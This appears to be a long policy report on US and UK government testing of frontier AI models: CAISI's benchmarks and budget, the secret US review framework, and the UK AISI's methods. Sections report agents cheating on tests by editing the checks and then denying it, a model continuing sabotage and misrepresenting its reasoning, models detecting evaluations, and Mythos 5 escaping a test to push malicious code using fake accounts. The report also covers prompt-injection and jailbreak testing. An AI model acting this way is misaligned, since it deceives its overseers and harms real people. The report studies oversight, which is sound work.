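| School mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Attacking a browser (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

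The models score so close to the maximum on the first two tests that the results hardly separate them. The two software tests are more informative. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 36 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps secret. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers can train on public questions, sometimes without meaning to, which may partly explain why GLM-5.2 trailed by more on PortBench, though PortBench is also harder.

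To combine such different tests, CAISI used item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students who had answered different questions. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. On the scale of CAISI's charts, the odds that the model solves the task are

odds = 10^((θᵢ − δⱼ)/400)

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. With 400 points more, it has odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%. CAISI fitted the ability and difficulty scores to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks. It found GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. In hacking, it found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2.

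The method treats ability as a single quantity, but the table shows GLM-5.2 equalling Opus 4.8 in mathematics and science while scoring little more than half as much at attacking a browser. CAISI partly dealt with this by fitting a separate scale for hacking. The "six months behind" estimate still depends heavily on which tests CAISI included in the average, and adding more school mathematics would probably have made the Chinese model look better.

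CAISI also built a simulated office with AI-generated emails, calendars and documents, and tried to hijack agents working in it by hiding instructions in those files. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that invents attacks, keeps the most successful and varies them. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

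The tests of safeguards gave mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI set without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Thirty requests is a small sample, and by the 3/n rule, a model that refused all of them might still comply with as many as one in ten similar requests.

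A more serious objection is that CAISI tested the models under different conditions. It tested the American models with all the protections their customers get, including separate programs that screen requests, but ran GLM-5.2 without any such screening. CAISI explained that someone who downloads the model would run it that way, and warned that Z.ai's own online service might give different results. This is a sensible way to find out what a criminal could do with the download, where even the model's own refusals offer little protection because users can remove them. A company can learn much less from it about whether Chinese developers are more careless than American ones. An American open-weight model would have been a fairer comparison, but the American models that CAISI named in these tests were all closed.

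Even so, the report is better than the politics of its subject might suggest. CAISI disclosed its test settings, reproduced two of Z.ai's scores to check for mistakes, and acknowledged that its mathematics scores would have been 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. It also credited a Chinese model with good security where the test results supported this.

### Agents that cheat

CAISI found in its own research that AI agents try to cheat on standardised tests. An agent on a hacking exercise may search the web for someone else's solution instead of finding the flaw. An agent that has to repair a program so that it passes a set of checks may change the checks instead. A scoring program that uses only the final result will count both as successes.

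Cheating can mislead testers in two ways. If an agent copied the answer, its score overstates its skill, and a government might restrict a model that is less capable than it looks. But if an agent found an unexpected way around the rules, it has shown an ability that could be dangerous outside the test, and testers who simply delete the result will miss it. Testers therefore have to read the records of what each agent did. A single ExploitBench run can contain 300 messages, and a small staff cannot read thousands of runs, so they need other AI models to do most of the reading. Cutting off the internet would stop some of the copying but make the test less like a real attack.

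### DualChem

The centre relies on outside partners for some tests. It has research agreements with RAND, SecureBio and several universities, as well as with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI. These agreements give it access to private benchmarks that it could not easily afford to build.

In October 2026 Scale released DualChem, the first product of its agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as 600 chemistry questions that someone could ask for a good or a bad purpose, such as how to synthesise a particular molecule. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a competent criminal would avoid making. The government chose chemistry, experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them.

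Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. They usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it. Scale found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although its researchers had expected one.

DualChem could help the government notice when models become much better at this kind of chemistry. It tests models without human users, so it cannot measure how much they would help a beginner, though Scale's research lead described that as one of the project's aims. Scale also has a conflict of interest, because Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025 and develops the kind of models that the test is meant to assess. Scale says it has kept the questions away from the models, but the government should check that for itself.

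### Money, staff and computers

The centre has about $15 million to spend in 2026, roughly a sixth of what Britain's institute has. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, $10 million comes from Congress and the other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances government computer projects.

Hardly anyone defends this level of funding. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told lawmakers the centre would benefit from more resources, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* page. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger centre.

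The centre has a small staff, but Transformer reports that people in Washington rate its technical talent among the best in the government. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend. Some staff have left, however, and NIST's usual difficulty in recruiting AI researchers is probably worse for an office whose leadership keeps changing.

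The small budget may also affect the results. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented Nvidia chips and limited how much text an agent could read and write on each task. It acknowledged that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, its software and this limit. The limit hardly matters for ranking models, as long as it is the same for all of them. It matters more for judging how dangerous a model is, because an attacker with a larger budget could let the model keep trying, so a tester with little money will tend to underestimate what the model can do.

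### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, to lead the centre. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which earlier that year had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose. The administration could legitimately ask whether a former employee would judge the company fairly, but it could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic, as agencies routinely do with people from industry.

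Chris Fall replaced Burns, and soon afterwards, on 5 May, the department announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change for an administration that had wanted innovation without guardrails. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that visitors first got an error message and were later redirected to the centre's home page. The department gave no reason. The testing seems to have continued, so officials may have objected only to the publicity, but companies and the public could not have known that.

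Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). Until then, NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, would also run the centre. In early November Raman was still doing both jobs.

### What the June order stopped

On 9 June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. The halt was to last while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Trump had signed the order a week earlier, and it set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. CAISI could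 still test models and share the results inside the government.

Officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The security concern would justify keeping some details secret, such as which requests got past a model's safeguards. It is a weaker argument for withholding overall scores, which contain no instructions for an attacker and are often published by AI companies themselves.

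Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in testing but asked them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, shows that CAISI finished the assessment after the reported order. The government has not released the order, so it is unclear why the assessment went ahead. The order may never have covered Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan specifically directed NIST to evaluate and, where appropriate, report on publicly. Alternatively, officials may have made an exception or lifted the halt for a time.

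The first explanation best fits what happened next. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from 8 November, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. In late November NIST still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as the centre's news. Other work continued to appear, including DualChem and NIST's draft on measuring uplift, so the halt seems to have mainly affected reports about American models. Even for those models the halt was not complete, because the GLM-5.2 assessment includes hacking scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for comparison.

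If that is right, the centre can publish a Chinese model's weaknesses but not an American one's. Even if each report were accurate, readers would get a distorted picture of which models are dangerous.

### The decisions on Mythos and Fable

Days after the reported order, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. This was the kind of decision the centre might have been built for. Anthropic had first limited Mythos to selected organisations, which used it to look for security flaws, and had then released a version with more safeguards to the public in June. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 13 June that the company would disable both models for all customers.

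CAISI belongs to the department that formally made this decision, and it seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. Fall was also briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer found that the centre played only a minor part in the outcome. The people who influenced it were competing for the president's attention, and they included former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The centre also played only a minor part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

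A testing body doesn't have to decide whether to block a product, and there is a good case for leaving that decision to elected officials. NIST publishes its face recognition results, so anyone can see when a buyer ignores them. But with Mythos and Fable, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials followed the centre's findings, overruled them or never read them. Neither Anthropic nor anyone who thought the models should stay offline could cite a published result to support their case.

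Transformer also notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety documents for these models credit several discoveries to the British institute and none to CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because CAISI reports to developers in confidence and they choose what to publish.

### Closer to the White House

By the autumn the centre's place in the government was in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to manage the centre jointly. If the report is correct, the instruction to stop publishing came from one of the people already running the centre, and Budd had written to the two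 officials in charge of it.

A White House official said the reason for the move was that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. That is hard to dispute after the Mythos affair. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

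Critics feared that the White House might change or bury findings to please the technology industry. No one has produced evidence that it has altered a result, but such evidence would be hard to find under this arrangement, because the officials who could suppress a finding about an American model also control whether the public learns that the finding exists. Moving the staff might get the people in charge to read the centre's work, but an order allowing the centre to publish would do more to make others believe its findings.

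## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier models

The reported order to CAISI to stop publishing was supposed to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Under the executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the NSA decides which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling, and the government keeps its tests and threshold secret. In August the White House finished a framework for examining those models before release. It has shown the framework to AI companies but not to the public.

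### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) 60 days to complete two tasks in consultation with NIST and several White House officials.

The agencies' first job was to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define. The NSA's director decides whether each model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. NIST had a say in designing the tests, but the order does not require the director to consult it when applying them.

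The threshold concerns only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a nerve agent would not bring a model under the framework. CAISI can still test for such risks under its own agreements with developers.

The second job was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government early access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will also get early access.

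The order lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to the trusted partners, not up to 30 days before public release, as news reports often say. If a company planned to release a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public. But "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could still meet the terms by handing over the model one day before the partners get it.

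Section 3(c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models, but Section 5 leaves every agency's existing powers intact. The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the department gave the company ninety minutes to comply and relied on a power that no one had ever used to control access to an AI model. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who felt forced into the voluntary process would have to sue under some other law.

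The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. It also warned that storing sensitive details about models on federal computers would give hackers a new target. The law firm Ropes & Gray thought the voluntary terms could become an expected standard of care, putting pressure on companies that stayed out. That seems likely, especially after June, because a company that has watched the government take a competitor's product off the market has a strong reason to volunteer.

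### What is known about the August framework

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework had been complete by its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the framework's contents, saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

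White House staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Three people familiar with the discussions confirmed that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Allied governments also had to guess at its contents.

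Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from the order, which calls for terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders. They do not know which companies have joined, how long a review normally takes, or what happens if the NSA finds something alarming on day 29. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments. Britain's institute relies on such sharing.

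By September a coalition from both left and right wanted the framework published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. These developers may have the most to worry about, because they cannot take back a model's published weights if the NSA later decides that the model is covered.

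### The records request

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes authoritarian government in the United States, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August. It used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. It also asked who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. The request included GOLD EAGLE, a clearing house for software flaws that the White House had set up in July under another part of the order.

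The national cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued, and stressed that it wanted only the unclassified rules around the classified tests and thresholds. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework.

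The White House science office released the first records within days, but nearly all of the 132 pages were blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government withheld everything it had found in response. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the government as refusing to release key documents despite the September agreement. The government still had to list what it withheld, and that list is the best public evidence about the framework. The details below come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release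 Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld records | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security secrets, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps confidential, Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects privileged advice inside the government.

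The framework is seven pages long, while NIST took more than a hundred to explain why it chose one cipher over four others. Seven pages could cover the main terms of access, but probably not a detailed account of how the government judges a model. The messages also show that the government was clearing partners for early access in June, more than a month before the framework was finished.

The White House official described the framework to reporters in August as unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with the claim to Exemption 1, because that exemption covers only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, which the rules allow under strict conditions even after someone has requested a document. The seven pages may also include some detail of the secret threshold, but the government could usually black that out and release the rest. The government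 told Protect Democracy, however, that it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

The use of Exemption 5 for the framework is also open to challenge. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption protects advice leading up to a decision but not the rules an agency applies as its working law. If the framework was complete by 1 August, it looks more like a rule than advice. The government could respond that companies were still discussing a draft on 4 August, as Forlini's report suggests, or that the document is a privileged communication with the president. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these questions by early November, and judges seldom overrule officials on what would harm national security.

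The government pointed to the draft executive order, which it is also withholding, as the legal authority for the framework. A voluntary programme may need little authority, since officials can generally accept help that a company offers, but they would need much more to punish a company that refused.

### The case for secrecy

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* notes that the White House has defended secrecy for parts of the evaluation. The argument for keeping the tests themselves secret is strong. A realistic hacking test contains a target, a weakness and a way to recognise success, so criminals could use a published set to practise attacks. If the NSA built some tests around unpatched software flaws, publishing them would put everyone who uses the software at risk. The choice of tests could also show foreign governments which attack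 methods the NSA considers most promising.

Developers could also train their models on published tests, which is why NIST withholds its face photographs. On a hacking test, a developer who wanted to avoid review could instead train the model to refuse those particular tasks. The model's score would drop below the threshold, even though it could still do similar work for an attacker who phrased the request differently.

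Keeping test results secret is easier to justify before a model's release than after it. If testers find that a model can break into a common type of firewall, the firewall's maker needs time to fix the flaw. Security researchers routinely wait weeks or months before publishing a flaw for the same reason.

None of this is a reason for the government to hide who may take part, how long a review lasts or how a company can contest a decision, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing those things.

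### What outsiders cannot check

Without published criteria, nobody outside the process can tell whether the government treats similar models alike. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement in late June to limit its newest models to partners vetted by the government. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had received an order with a ninety-minute deadline. Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous, or OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic's experience. The administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its technology may also have played a part.

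The tests might also be bad ones. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, quotes its fellow Aya Ibrahim as objecting that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Even a small choice can change the outcome. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a test system on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

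1 − (1 − 0.2)ᵏ

which is 20% for one attempt and 89% for ten. If the threshold were a 50% success rate, the same model would be well below it or well above it, depending on how many attempts the testers allowed. Ten attempts may be the more realistic choice, since few attackers give up after one. But the NSA could allow one company's model a single attempt and another's ten, and only the testers would know.

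Early access for trusted partners raises the question of favouritism. A security company that gets a powerful model a month before its rivals can find more flaws and win more customers, and a bank can fix its systems while other banks are still exposed. The government told Protect Democracy that it draws the partners from confidential customer lists that the AI companies submitted. That would explain the claim of business secrecy, but it also suggests that already being a customer of a large AI company helps a firm become a partner. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that this administration has used its regulatory power to play companies off against one another and should not expect blind trust. This doesn't prove that anyone has received an unfair advantage, but outsiders can't tell whether the selection is fair or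 corrupt.

Secrecy can also slow safety research. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis. Researchers could read both but could not find out whether the government tests for this kind of failure.

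The Dual_EC_DRBG affair makes these complaints harder to dismiss. Outside cryptographers found the possible backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG because they could read the standard. In the new process, the NSA helps write the test, sets the threshold with the other agencies and judges each model, but nothing is published for outsiders to examine.

### Publishing the rules but not the questions

The government could publish its methods, thresholds, reasons and summary results, and withhold only the test items. This would meet most of the objections on both sides, though some parts are easier to publish than others.

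Testing methods are the easiest part of the framework to publish. The government could describe the kinds of task, the number of attempts, the tools and computing power a model gets, and how testers score partial success, all without revealing any targets. CAISI published much of this for its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 in July 2026. Outside experts could then point out, for example, that the testers had allowed too little time.

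Publishing the thresholds is harder to justify, because a developer could try to keep a model just below a known line, but the government would still lose little. The order already lets officials share their assessments with developers, so the companies best placed to stay below the line may know roughly where it is. A company can also avoid a voluntary review by declining it. An attacker would learn very little from a threshold on a hidden test, since a score of 60% on unknown tasks contains no instructions. From the published numbers, Congress and smaller developers would learn how dangerous a model has to be before the government acts.

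The reasons for a decision will sometimes include secrets. An official could still publish a short statement that a model reached the threshold on a certain type of task, without revealing the flaw it exploited. The official could also delay summary results until the model is released or the affected software is repaired. Those results might draw criminals to the most capable models, but AI companies already advertise their models' capabilities.

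The US government already handles software flaws in much this way. When the NSA finds an unknown flaw, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for spying. The rules were secret until the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained a partly redacted copy in 2015. In November 2017 the Trump administration published a fuller charter, which names the agencies and lists what they must consider. The individual decisions remain classified. Critics still complain that they can't check those decisions, but they can argue about the criteria, and the NSA has continued its work.

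AI tests would still have the same weakness, because outsiders could read the method and miss a broken test, such as one in which the target crashes by itself and every model appears to succeed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes addressing this with assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose staff already work on classified projects and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision. The think tank also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

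Both ideas are sensible, though the assessors would be less independent than they sound. The Defense Department sponsors the centres named in the proposal, and the NSA is part of that department. A centre that often embarrassed the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. The government could reduce the problem by having the assessors report to Congress as well, and by publishing old test items once they are no longer dangerous, so that outsiders could check at least some of the NSA's earlier judgements.

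### The White House Accord

Testing before release cannot catch everything that goes wrong inside an AI company. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in an internal test. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord, which relies on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. An internal control is a routine safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve an AI agent's access to the internet. Auditors check whether staff follow the rule, and directors are responsible for making sure managers fix the problems the auditors find.

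The Accord's layers of oversight resemble those for public companies' accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required managers to assess their financial controls and outside auditors to check many of those assessments. The Act also created a board to write rules for the auditors and inspect their work. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The Accord, by contrast, is an agreement between companies and the White House, with no comparable statute behind it.

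The Super Intelligence Force oversees the Accord. A demand for incident reports followed in October, and on 3 December the participants agreed on deadlines for the rest. The companies are to have external auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January, so the companies will hire auditors before the audit standards are ready. The auditors can use the time to learn how a company works, but neither side can know yet how much work the audit will involve or whether the auditor has the right skills.

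Who writes the control standards matters more than the deadlines. If each company writes its own, an auditor can confirm only that the company did what it had chosen to do, which is also the main weakness of NIST's risk management framework. If the six companies write them together, they will probably choose controls that all six can already meet. If the government writes them, it could ask for more, but it would need technical staff, and NIST's testing centre has few to spare. Anyone else would also have little time to comment, because the end of January is only 59 days after the December agreement. NIST is allowing 90 days for comments on its draft about uplift alone.

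The Accord cannot create fines, because that takes a statute. A company that breaks its commitments could still face consequences under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a business that misleads customers about its safeguards, and agencies can stop buying the company's products. The Commerce Department might also use export controls, as it did in June. But these powers were not designed to enforce the Accord, so a company cannot tell which failure would lead to which response. Officials could take one company's model off the market for a lapse they had overlooked at another.

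## The UK AI Security Institute: expertise without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the same American models as the US government's testing centre. It has far more money and staff than the centre, and it still publishes findings about American models. But like the centre, it has no legal powers and depends on agreements with the developers. For 17 days in the autumn of 2026, it lost early access to new American models because the White House had asked the developers to hold them back.

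### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the British government announced a taskforce on large AI models with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge in June and reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In November, when Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Ministers set it up without legislation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, much as the US Commerce Department set up its own institute inside NIST the same month.

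Setting up the institute inside a ministry saved time because the government didn't have to wait for Parliament to pass a bill. It also made working with the security services easier. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes close work with defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which protects British networks.

The institute pays its technical staff more than civil servants usually earn. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered about £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills. The top figure was worth roughly $190,000, more than NIST plans to pay its new AI scientists but far below what the leading companies offer. Even so, AISI hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count this recruitment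 among AISI's main successes. The chance to test unreleased models from several rival companies is probably part of the attraction.

AISI has a budget of about £66 million a year and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. In mid-2026, Transformer put its funding at almost six times the US centre's and its staff at more than three times, or nearly twice as much money per person. Some of the money goes to outside researchers. AISI also has priority access to public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has over 5,400 Nvidia chips. These machines are most useful for open-weight models and AISI's own experiments, because closed models usually run on computers their developers control.

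### How AISI tests a model before release

AISI and the developer first agree which version of the model the testers will get, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. The access can be extensive. When AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI let the testers read the reasoning of the program that screens users' requests, so they could see why an attack had failed and improve it.

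The testers then measure what the model can do, for example in biology, chemistry and hacking, and how well it works without supervision. They run many of these tests with Inspect, a free program that AISI wrote. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it too. This makes results easier to compare, because two laboratories can give a model the same tools and scoring rules.

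Next, specialists attack the safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, and record how long it takes to find one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement, but that testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way.

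The time it takes to break something is a sensible measure when nobody can make it unbreakable. Burglar-resistant safes get similar ratings, and a TL-30 rating means that a safe withstood 30 minutes of attack with tools. But a thief has to attack each safe separately, while someone who finds a universal jailbreak after seven hours can post it online for others to use in seconds.

AISI reports its findings privately to the developer, which decides what to fix, and AISI may then test again. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses and that some had led to fixes. Developers also credit AISI with finding several flaws in their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. A developer's public credit is better evidence than AISI's own claims, because the developer has no obvious reason to exaggerate the flaws in its product.

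AISI publishes some results later, but does not always name the models. Its December 2026 study identified one model only by the code name DERWENT and did not disclose who had built it. Buyers can use NIST's face recognition tables to avoid a bad product, but they cannot do this when a model is identified only by a code name.

The version that AISI tests may also differ from the one that customers get. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that AISI first tested differed substantially in ability from the final one. Developers keep training their models until shortly before release, so early testing leaves more time for fixes but gives a less accurate picture of the released model.

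AISI does not certify models. It has no pass mark, and a developer can release a model whatever the testers found.

### What AISI found in 2026

In May AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is more than a fivefold increase each year. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI said that the most recent models had substantially exceeded this trend. A government can use such a figure without setting a pass mark, since it suggests how quickly banks and hospitals need to improve their defences.

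In July AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. CAISI had also caught agents cheating, but the British result also shows that testers cannot rely on asking a model whether it followed the rules.

AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. It found that Mythos Preview did so at roughly twice the rate of an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, and was significantly more likely to produce output that misrepresented its written reasoning. A later model, Opus 4.7, did not appear to behave this way. AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might have recognised that they were being tested.

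### The test that reached real people

In July 2026, an AISI test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 went badly wrong. The test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, because a real attacker would have it, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

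In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. AISI (2026) reported that the attack caused no real-world harm.

AISI published an incident report on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes three changes: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how AISI designs them. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

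AISI was quick and open about its mistake, but it decided for itself, with support from the NCSC, when its laboratory was safe enough to reopen. A biology laboratory that works with dangerous viruses has to satisfy an outside inspector, and a body that runs dangerous AI models with their safeguards off arguably should too.

AISI's researchers then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to find out why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

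Newer models behaved better in this exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about the reason. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have detected the test. If they detected it, the improvement might disappear outside testing.

### When a model suspects a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. On 2 December 2026 AISI published new evidence about it in a study of monitoring, introduced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026). In 96% of cases in tests before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon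 wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

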